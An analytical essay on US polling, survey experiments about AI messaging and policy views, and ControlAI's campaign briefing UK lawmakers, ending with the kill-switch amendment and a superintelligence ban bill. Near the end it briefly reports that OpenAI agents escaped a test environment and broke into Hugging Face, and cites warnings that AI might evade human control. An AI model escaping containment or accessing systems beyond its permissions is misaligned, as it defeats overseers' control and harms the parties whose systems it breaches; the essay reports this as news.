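Questions about whether AI is moving too fast avoid technical terms and dates. The poll that Labow reported asked one such question. Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that represents the US population, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Overall, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and a smaller majority of Republicans, 54%.

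Respondents also rated what the government should prioritise. Human control of AI and protection for workers came first. Only about half thought promoting innovation was extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Competing with China, one of the main arguments against slowing AI down, came last, with slightly fewer rating it that highly. The order is more informative than the percentages because respondents could rate every priority as important.

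Republicans rated economic growth and competition with China more highly than Democrats did, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm. Only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would handle AI better, and about three in ten said neither would. The 39% of all adults who trusted neither party on AI therefore included many Democrats and Republicans as well as independents.

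Other pollsters make people choose between speed and care. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored careful development to manage risks and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, offered a similar choice in June 2026, with a "not sure" option, and found 68% for moving carefully and 25% for moving quickly. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that when another Fox News poll asked about the pace directly, six in ten voters said "too quickly" and a third said "about the right pace".

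Few people object to care, so asking whether AI developers should be careful tends to produce a higher figure. It may also hide disagreement between the parties, which were only 11 points apart on moving carefully in Narrative Strategies' poll. People who think AI is moving at the right pace, or who want it to go faster, can still want developers to be careful.

### Where these beliefs come from

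Heavy users of AI seem more comfortable with it than other people. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US adults about the effect they expected AI to have. On one question, 34% of heavy users expected a negative effect, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. Almost a quarter of non-users were not sure, compared with 5% of heavy users.

Younger adults, however, use AI more than older adults and are more pessimistic about it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, compared with half of those over 60. Yet on the same Annenberg question, 53% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults were also more likely than older ones to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Heavy use may make people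 view AI more favourably, or people who already like AI may use it more. Either way, something else must be making young people pessimistic, and worry about finding a first job is an obvious candidate.

Even the age pattern is uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* describes a poll in which people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say AI was advancing too quickly, at 79%. AP-NORC found the reverse on almost the same question, so neither result is a sound basis for a communication strategy.

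The same article links pessimism to work, reporting that three-quarters of people who were very worried about job loss were pessimistic about AI's future effects. But the two answers overlap, because job loss is one of the effects people have in mind and generally anxious people will tend to give both. In the AP report, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern and imagined self-driving trucks running along the motorway all day. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. His fears may come from his work, from films or from both, and he may not know which.

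The evidence on news coverage is weaker. The Swedish sociologists suggest that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which honoured the researchers behind the AI system AlphaFold, may have raised expectations of medical breakthroughs. But the prize was announced on 9 October, less than two weeks before the survey ended, so most respondents had probably answered already. Earlier coverage of AI in medicine could still have influenced their answers, but the survey didn't ask what people had read or watched.

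Political leaders may also shape these views. Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and Republicans are less likely than Democrats to say it is moving too fast. Some Republicans may have taken their view from him, while others may have disliked regulation long before he spoke about AI. Feelings about the current government can also affect answers to questions that appear to be about technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 32% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats expected AI to improve the effectiveness and efficiency of government over the next ten years. That gap may have little to do with AI, because the president is a Republican.

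In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues think people's views depend on whom they expect to win and lose. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect things like prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. A significant part of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and make workers' skills redundant. These people tended to prefer policies that delay job losses, while those with more favourable beliefs tended to prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs also followed party lines.

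Borwein and colleagues use "causal beliefs" to mean beliefs about what AI causes. Because respondents answered only once, the survey doesn't show whether these beliefs themselves cause anything. A voter may want to protect jobs because she thinks AI will replace workers, or she may have heard both ideas from a party she already supported. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, writes that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views on new technology. That is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people over time or randomly varying what they hear from their leaders.

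Karger and colleagues' results also suggest that different beliefs about the pace of AI progress are not the main reason people disagree over policy. The economists and members of the public they surveyed gave similar odds of rapid progress but wanted different responses. Among the economists, 71.8% supported retraining and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee, while the public supported both. The experts' disagreement about the long-run economy likewise came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and much less from how soon they expected such AI to arrive.

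## Experiments that test whether messages about AI change policy views

Survey experiments can show whether expecting fast AI progress changes what people want from government, which ordinary surveys can't. Menon and Zhang's experiment is the most relevant here because its texts differed in how soon AI would take people's jobs.

### Three dates for the same forecast

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the texts participants read, in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in a wide range of professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each text gave a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the control group got no date.

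Respondents then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how sure they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including universal basic income, job retraining, limits on automation and more money for AI research.

Although the three texts together raised concern but not support for the policies, only the 2060 text raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount on its own. It would be easy to conclude that distant warnings work better than near ones, but that requires comparing the 2060 group directly with the other two. With groups of this size, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would count as significant and one of 0.10 would not, though the two are practically the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

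Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". People who read about the rapid progress of models such as ChatGPT and Claude predicted that automation would come only slightly sooner.

That makes the policy result harder to interpret. If a text works by changing a belief, its effect on policy views is its effect on the belief multiplied by the belief's effect on those views. Suppose a text shifts people's expected date by 0.1 standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation would change support for retraining by 0.3. The text would then change support by 0.03, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The result is therefore good evidence that reading a few paragraphs with a date in them has little effect on policy views, but much weaker evidence about the effect of coming to believe the date.

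Zhang's earlier work partly fills this gap. Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which she made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies that prepare workers for new technology. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) point out that Zhang's information did change people's factual beliefs about the risk of automation, so at least some people took in the message without changing their policy views.

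*AI labor politics* similarly reports that the spread of industrial robots increased support for the far right and economic nationalism, but produced no backlash against the robots themselves. Technology can therefore affect how people vote without making them want it regulated.

### How large an effect the experiment could miss

Finding no effect is informative only if the experiment would probably have noticed one. Statistical power is the chance that it would. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and with two groups of n people each, the smallest effect they can detect with that power, in standard deviations, is about

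2.8 × √(2/n)

If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had 610 people, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect by comparing one text with the control group was 0.16 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so that effect is 8 points. If one of the texts had raised support for retraining from 50% to 56%, the comparison would have missed it almost half the time. Pooling the three texts lowers the smallest reliably detectable effect to 0.13 standard deviations, or between 6 and 7 points.

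Where the measured effect was close to zero, the experiment rules out the possibility that the text won over one reader in ten, but not that it won over one in 25. Campaigners might be very pleased with the smaller effect, but researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to detect it reliably.

The choice of policies is a more serious limitation. A basic income and retraining help people who lose their jobs, and limits on automation restrict employers who would replace workers with machines. None of these would require a frontier developer to test a model before release or to report an accident. We can't infer from the results how the same texts would affect support for a law like the RAISE Act.

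### Political statements in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used a bigger sample and a more forceful message. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 to find out why political parties said so little about AI.

A lack of public concern was not the reason, since 66% of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. Few knew much about the technology. Only 24% correctly said that language models work by prediction rather than by following fixed rules or replicating the human brain.

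The other respondents first read one of three invented statements by a politician. In the optimistic version, the politician forecast higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician forecast worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement, so they read it more closely than most people would read a real one. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

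| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement's effect of 6.7 points is about 0.14 standard deviations. A comparison between groups the size of Menon and Zhang's would miss an effect that large about three times in ten, and one as large as the balanced statement's about seven times in ten. The two experiments may therefore disagree less than they seem to, although one found an effect and the other did not.

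Wanting politicians to "intervene" is also vague. When respondents chose from nine specific policies, all three statements raised support for regulation, redistribution and education slightly and by similar amounts. Even the optimistic statement did so, which suggests that people were reacting more to the subject than to the argument. But readers of the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did.

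A couple of months later, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining differences in policy views. Donald Trump had won the US election and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, and the smaller sample could have hidden a weak effect. Still, the result suggests that most of a single message's effect on support will fade.

Battiston and colleagues think the parties had good reason to say little about AI. Parties tend to look for issues that divide voters and energise their own side, and in late 2024 AI was not such an issue. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, and the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, so both moved people towards the middle.

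The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is stronger than its results justify. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement, the closest to what a campaigner for regulation would say, had no significant effect. Willingness was also a poor guide to action, since only about 3% of the sample later signed on Change.org. The researchers could not match those signatures to the statements people had read.

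### Messages about electricity and extinction

All these messages were about work. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about the environment instead and found large effects on people's beliefs. Some of their 2,142 US respondents read that AI can save energy, for example in buildings. Others read about AI models' electricity use and the carbon emissions from training them. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

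Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. On a scale of the same length, it rose by 5.4 points after the negative text and fell by 4.2 after the positive one. Brodeur and colleagues present both changes as findings in their abstract, but they tested only for changes in the direction they had predicted, which makes the usual 5% threshold easier to reach. The fall still missed that threshold (P = 0.069). The rise met it (P = 0.027), but would narrowly miss it on the more common test for a change in either direction.

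The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, almost four times as much as it reduced support for regulation. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this is because the text was about energy efficiency in buildings, so it gave people a direct reason to want that subsidy.

Half of the texts came from a scientist and half from a news outlet, and the source made almost no difference. But the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientific authority. We can't tell from this result whether people would believe an independent evaluator more readily than the head of an AI company.

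Warnings about the pace of AI often concern catastrophe, and critics object that they distract from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all of them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

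The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the next, larger experiment did not reproduce this. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

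*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not in institutions. The distinction is fair, because a survey respondent can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, while a legislature that devotes its hearings to one risk has less time for another.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about their support for AI governance and for a petition, but the article reports only how participants judged the risks. It therefore doesn't show whether readers who became more worried about catastrophe also wanted more regulation.

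### Using AI and watching it work

Using AI first-hand might change people's policy views where reading about it can't. In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked 1,041 working-age people in Britain with ChatGPT accounts to do three office tasks: improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

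Those in the ChatGPT group did not think their jobs were at greater risk. They became more positive about AI and less supportive of government limits on its use. But they also favoured more progressive social policies and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants expected the technology to help them but hurt others, and thought the government should support those who were hurt.

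This is some evidence against the idea that people will demand regulation once they see what AI can do. But the participants used AI as a helpful assistant, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was much less capable than today's models. A demonstration in which AI does the whole job, or breaks into a computer system, might have a different effect.

Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Anelli and co-authors in 2025, in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most common core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Haslberger and colleagues cite a similar result from Gallego and co-authors (2022), who found that information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers.

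Both findings are relevant to Menon and Zhang's null result, because two of the policies they asked about, basic income and retraining, help workers instead of restricting the technology. If messages about AI mainly affect views on restrictions, support for those two policies was unlikely to change much.

Live events may persuade people more than short texts do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded development of advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most.

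The audience had chosen to attend, and people who already put the risk at 50% are hardly typical of the public. There was also no control group, so it is hard to tell whether the speaker persuaded them or they wanted to agree with someone they had just heard. Afterwards, 96% agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but agreeing with that statement commits them to much less than supporting a particular law would.

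### What people want from AI rules

Unlike the experiments described so far, which vary the message and then ask about policy, a conjoint experiment varies the policy itself. Researchers build proposals from randomly chosen features and ask people to choose between them, which shows how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. For each of three uses of AI (in the workplace, in policing and in warfare), respondents read a balanced account of the benefits and risks. They then saw pairs of proposals for governing that use, chose one from each pair and rated both. Each of the eight possible proposals aimed at either innovation or safety, gave authority to either the government or technology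 firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation (roughly 56% versus 44% of the time). If both proposals in a pair could have the same aim, as is usual in conjoint experiments, these figures understate the preference, because the aim can't affect a choice between proposals that share it. About six in ten people would then have chosen safety when the other proposal aimed at innovation.

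The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and they varied between countries. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and firms, so concern about jobs doesn't necessarily lead people to want the government in charge.

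People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. The experiment measured preferences without trying to change anyone's mind, so it doesn't show whether making people more worried would make them favour safer rules. The proposals also had no price and did not include a limit on the speed of AI development, so the results don't show how much people would give up for safety or whether they would vote to slow AI down.

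### Why a nearer date changes so little

Menon and Zhang's dates may have had so little effect because support was already high, as it was for staying at home in the Canadian chart experiment. In the conjoint experiment, even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. This explanation is less convincing for a basic income, which many Americans oppose. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement also increased demand for intervention from 64% to about 71%, even though support was already high.

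People may not have believed the dates. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, according to UC Merced. Disbelief would explain why people hardly changed their predictions, and why the nearer dates did not clearly increase worry. Doubts about 2026 had some merit, since economists still found no widespread displacement of workers in August of that year. But Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts. Disbelief also can't explain Zhang's earlier experiments, in which people's beliefs changed but their policy views stayed the same.

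If disbelief is the problem, evidence that experts agree might help, but none of these experiments tested that. Menon and Zhang's texts all attributed the forecast to experts, but the texts did not vary in how many experts shared it or whether those experts worked for AI companies.

Menon and Zhang designed their experiment around psychological distance. Construal level theory holds that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms, so a nearer threat should feel more real. Their results don't support the idea that bringing the date closer is enough. According to the abstract on UC Merced's website, this fits a wider literature in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. But the experiment was not a fair test of the theory, because people who didn't believe the 2026 date had no reason to feel that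 the threat was near. A worker can also accept an early date and still think that AI will replace other people first.

People may also have seen no connection between the speed of AI and the policy, which is probably the best explanation for the results on basic income and retraining. An earlier date is a reason to act sooner, but it isn't evidence for or against a basic income. Brodeur and colleagues' subsidy result fits this explanation, as does the German coronavirus experiment in which a better understanding of growth raised approval of contact restrictions but not of compulsory masks. However, Menon and Zhang also found no increase in support for limits on automation, which are clearly connected to its speed. That result must be due to disbelief or the sample size, unless nearer dates really don't affect support for such limits.

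Researchers could run a sharper test by asking about a decision that depends on how fast AI is advancing, such as whether Congress should require safety tests this year or wait for more evidence. Someone who expects very capable models in 2028 has a reason to answer differently from someone who expects them in 2060, even if both want the same rules in the end.

Newer experiments focus on beliefs, but they may not settle the question. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry and approved by Cornell's research ethics office in June 2026, has a planned sample of 1,500 participants, with 250 in each main group. By the formula above, a simple comparison of two of these groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.25 standard deviations or more, which is 12 to 13 percentage points on an evenly split question. If this trial also found no effect on policy views,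 it would not rule out effects as small as Menon and Zhang's experiment did.

*The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a study listed on the programme of an April 2026 conference, tests the effect of correcting people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs. People may find an estimate for their own job harder to dismiss than a predicted date for all jobs. But Zhang's earlier experiments also included job-specific information, and it did not change policy views, so there is some reason for doubt.

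## What policymakers know, and what happens when they are briefed

People in the message experiments read short texts and had no power to act on them, whereas a legislator can question an expert for 45 minutes and then propose a law. However, the evidence about legislators is less controlled, and much of it comes from the people who brief them.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and a different 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

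Just over half of the local officials in the sample did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject. In 2022, half of the municipal officials in the sample served about 5,000 people or fewer, so their answers are a poor guide to what members of Congress know.

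The timing suggests that ChatGPT caused the rise in support for regulation, but two surveys a year apart can't separate its effect from that of other events that year. It is also unclear which beliefs changed, because Hatz and colleagues didn't ask officials how fast they thought AI was advancing. The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The main analysis found no significant change in views on particular effects, such as those on jobs and misinformation, but it counted every "don't know" as a neutral answer. When the researchers instead estimated how those officials would have answered, they found that officials had become more pessimistic about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

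Support for particular policies, such as safety rules for AI systems, did not rise significantly. This may be because it is easier to agree that government should regulate AI than to agree on how. But each official rated only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year. By the formula used earlier for Menon and Zhang's experiment, samples of that size can reliably detect only changes of about 15 percentage points or more on an evenly split question. The survey could therefore have missed a ten-point rise in support for safety rules.

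In a small experiment, Hatz and colleagues also asked some randomly chosen officials to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100. They then asked all the officials about AI's long-term effect. The prompt made no significant difference to their answers.

These results are now dated. When the second survey ended, the leading model was GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about four minutes. Most newer evidence on what legislators know comes from advocates, who describe the people they happen to meet.

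### Small staffs and many subjects

ControlAI, a nonprofit, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people and that nobody could control. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with British parliamentarians and had briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. This is her impression, since she didn't test anyone, and ControlAI has some incentive to conclude that legislators need the briefings it offers.

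She attributes this to legislators' lack of time and staff. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. The same few people have to cover everything from bus services to defence, so they can rarely spend a week finding out what a time horizon measures.

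An American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes in a later post, describes similar gaps in Washington. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some with seats on a Judiciary Committee, were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is. These are anecdotes, and an advocate will remember the most striking ones.

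Legislators also hear from people with more resources. According to Mass_Driver, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress, though those lobbyists presumably worked on many subjects besides AI. In Britain, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry between October 2024 and December 2025. At the technology department, companies and other industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. lgonza and a co-author compiled the British figures from official disclosures, and they point out that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

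Companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to say that it is advancing quickly, so lobbying doesn't necessarily keep legislators ignorant of the pace. García Martínez reports that several MPs and staffers had often heard from tech firms about AI's benefits and found it refreshing to hear about the risks. A legislator who hears mostly about the benefits could have a fairly accurate idea of the pace and still conclude that government should not interfere.

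### What ControlAI told lawmakers

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the fullest record of the campaign. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she held 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians, in person or online, and 14 with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

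She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because listeners will ask her to prove it. She shows them the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and the heads of AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lawmakers scan the signatories' names and sometimes remark on one they recognise. Some suspect the chief executives of hyping their products, as critics of Anthropic and OpenAI do. She answers that independent scientists have given the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

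At the end she asks for a signature on ControlAI's statement. Signatories recognise the warning about extinction, agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and call on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise came from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy. The word "extinction" made signing harder, and staffers and MPs who saw an early version told ControlAI that nobody would sign it.

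The statement contains no date and no rate of progress. The briefings were mainly about extinction and loss of control, so they are only indirect evidence of whether legislators respond to the pace of AI. Some of the objections García Martínez heard were about capability, though. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", and a time-horizon chart might have given that person a different impression of what AI can do.

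Other lawmakers raised objections that a chart could not resolve. One assumed that if an AI system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it. Another interrupted to ask what a single parliamentarian could do, and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier in the meeting.

### How quickly support grew

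By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. By February 2026, the campaign had more than 100 supporters. She says the first ten were the hardest to find, and that support then grew steadily with each briefing. Once there were 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and support spread more quickly.

The totals partly support this. By mid-May 2025 the campaign had about 24 supporters, one in three of 70 lawmakers, and had gained three or four a month since the first meetings. It then gained ten or eleven a month, passing 100 by late December, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Growth then slowed to five or six a month, bringing the total to 125 by 5 May 2026. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the figure as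 more than 125.

Growth in signatures quickened in 2025, but it had probably slowed by the time García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The most sympathetic lawmakers may have signed first. ControlAI may also have shifted from collecting signatures to getting existing supporters to speak and propose laws, in which case the signature count would understate its progress.

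She names two other causes for the campaign's success. Harms such as sexualised deepfakes had become harder to ignore, and AI's progress had become visible in everyday life, for example in self-driving cars. If she is right about the cars, the pace of progress matters more to legislators when they notice it themselves than when they see statistics about it.

### Testing the record

lgonza and the co-author assessed the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. They conclude that it is among the fastest in recent British politics. The assessment is not independent, as they acknowledge. Both belong to a group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft.

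The comparison covers ControlAI and eight other campaigns. The table shows three of the eight, with monthly rates calculated from their totals. Of ControlAI's 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs.

| Campaign | Supporters | Duration | All supporters per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 8 | 3 |
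| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7 | 7 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 4 | 3 |
| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 | 10 |

ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge depends on counting peers and members of devolved legislatures. Among MPs, it gained supporters at about the same rate as Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The 16-month count also starts in December 2024, although García Martínez dates her first meetings to September. Starting in September would lower ControlAI's rates by about a fifth.

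The other campaigns, however, started with familiar issues, while few people in Parliament had thought about superintelligence. The Big Ask also asked less of its supporters, who only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. But it led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet changed the law.

None of this shows how many lawmakers changed their minds because of a briefing. ControlAI reports that 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting. Emails from constituents account for an estimated five to ten signatures. Many of the remaining signatories may have followed colleagues they trusted, which would fit García Martínez's account of how support spread.

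The lawmakers she briefed had also chosen to attend, so they were probably more open to the subject of human extinction than colleagues who ignored the invitation. We therefore can't expect half of Parliament to sign if ControlAI briefed everyone. And without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of them would have come to support regulation anyway as AI appeared more often in the news.

ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing which lawmakers to invite first, then comparing their speeches, questions and votes with those of the lawmakers not yet invited. Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians. Its legislatures publish much of what they say, so researchers wouldn't need to rely on the campaign's own records.

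Signatories can also have different aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that she wanted superintelligence recognised as a security threat but also wanted serious investment in British AI. A supporter who mainly fears dependence on American models might vote for subsidies and against a ban.

### From signatures to bills

García Martínez reports that MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in debates in December 2025, and that the House of Lords discussed the threat twice in January. The debates had other influences besides the campaign. In the 8 January debate, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government how it would keep advanced AI controllable. He based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, that autonomous AI systems might one day evade human control.

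A more concrete proposal followed on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed amendment NC12 to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the organisation worked with Sobel on it. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement put their names to this specific power.

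The government did not endorse the proposal, Computer Weekly reported, and NC12 apparently never came to a vote. The Commons had not considered it by 3 June, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. When MPs debated the bill on 16 June, they voted on three amendments, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. Two were new clauses 13 and 14, and the third seems to have been an amendment on the right to a fair trial, which lost by 245 votes to 162 according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

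The bill then went to the Lords. UK Parliament's list of amendments for 21 August includes one from Baroness Kidron, who wanted to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered large language models and chatbots. This question is much narrower than whether a minister should be able to switch them off, but such details determine what a law does.

On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI drafted the bill, and people who broke the ban could face large fines or prison. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence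 ban, No 10 says no*).

The letter suggests that many lawmakers were willing to go further than ControlAI's original statement, which asked only for regulation. But Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government support, and such bills rarely become law. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* called the bill unlikely to progress much further and added that the government had rejected the idea of a kill switch.

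Events could explain much of the interest in September. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents the bill as following this and similar incidents. Around the time Sobel introduced the bill, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. I suspect that these events created much of the attention, and that ControlAI's earlier work meant a draft law and a willing sponsor were already available.

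The government remained reluctant to legislate. At the Labour Party conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

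By the end of November, Prime Minister Burnham had told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He added that AI systems that build their own successors had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but at least some of that contact was under his predecessor, and Burnham cited the institute.

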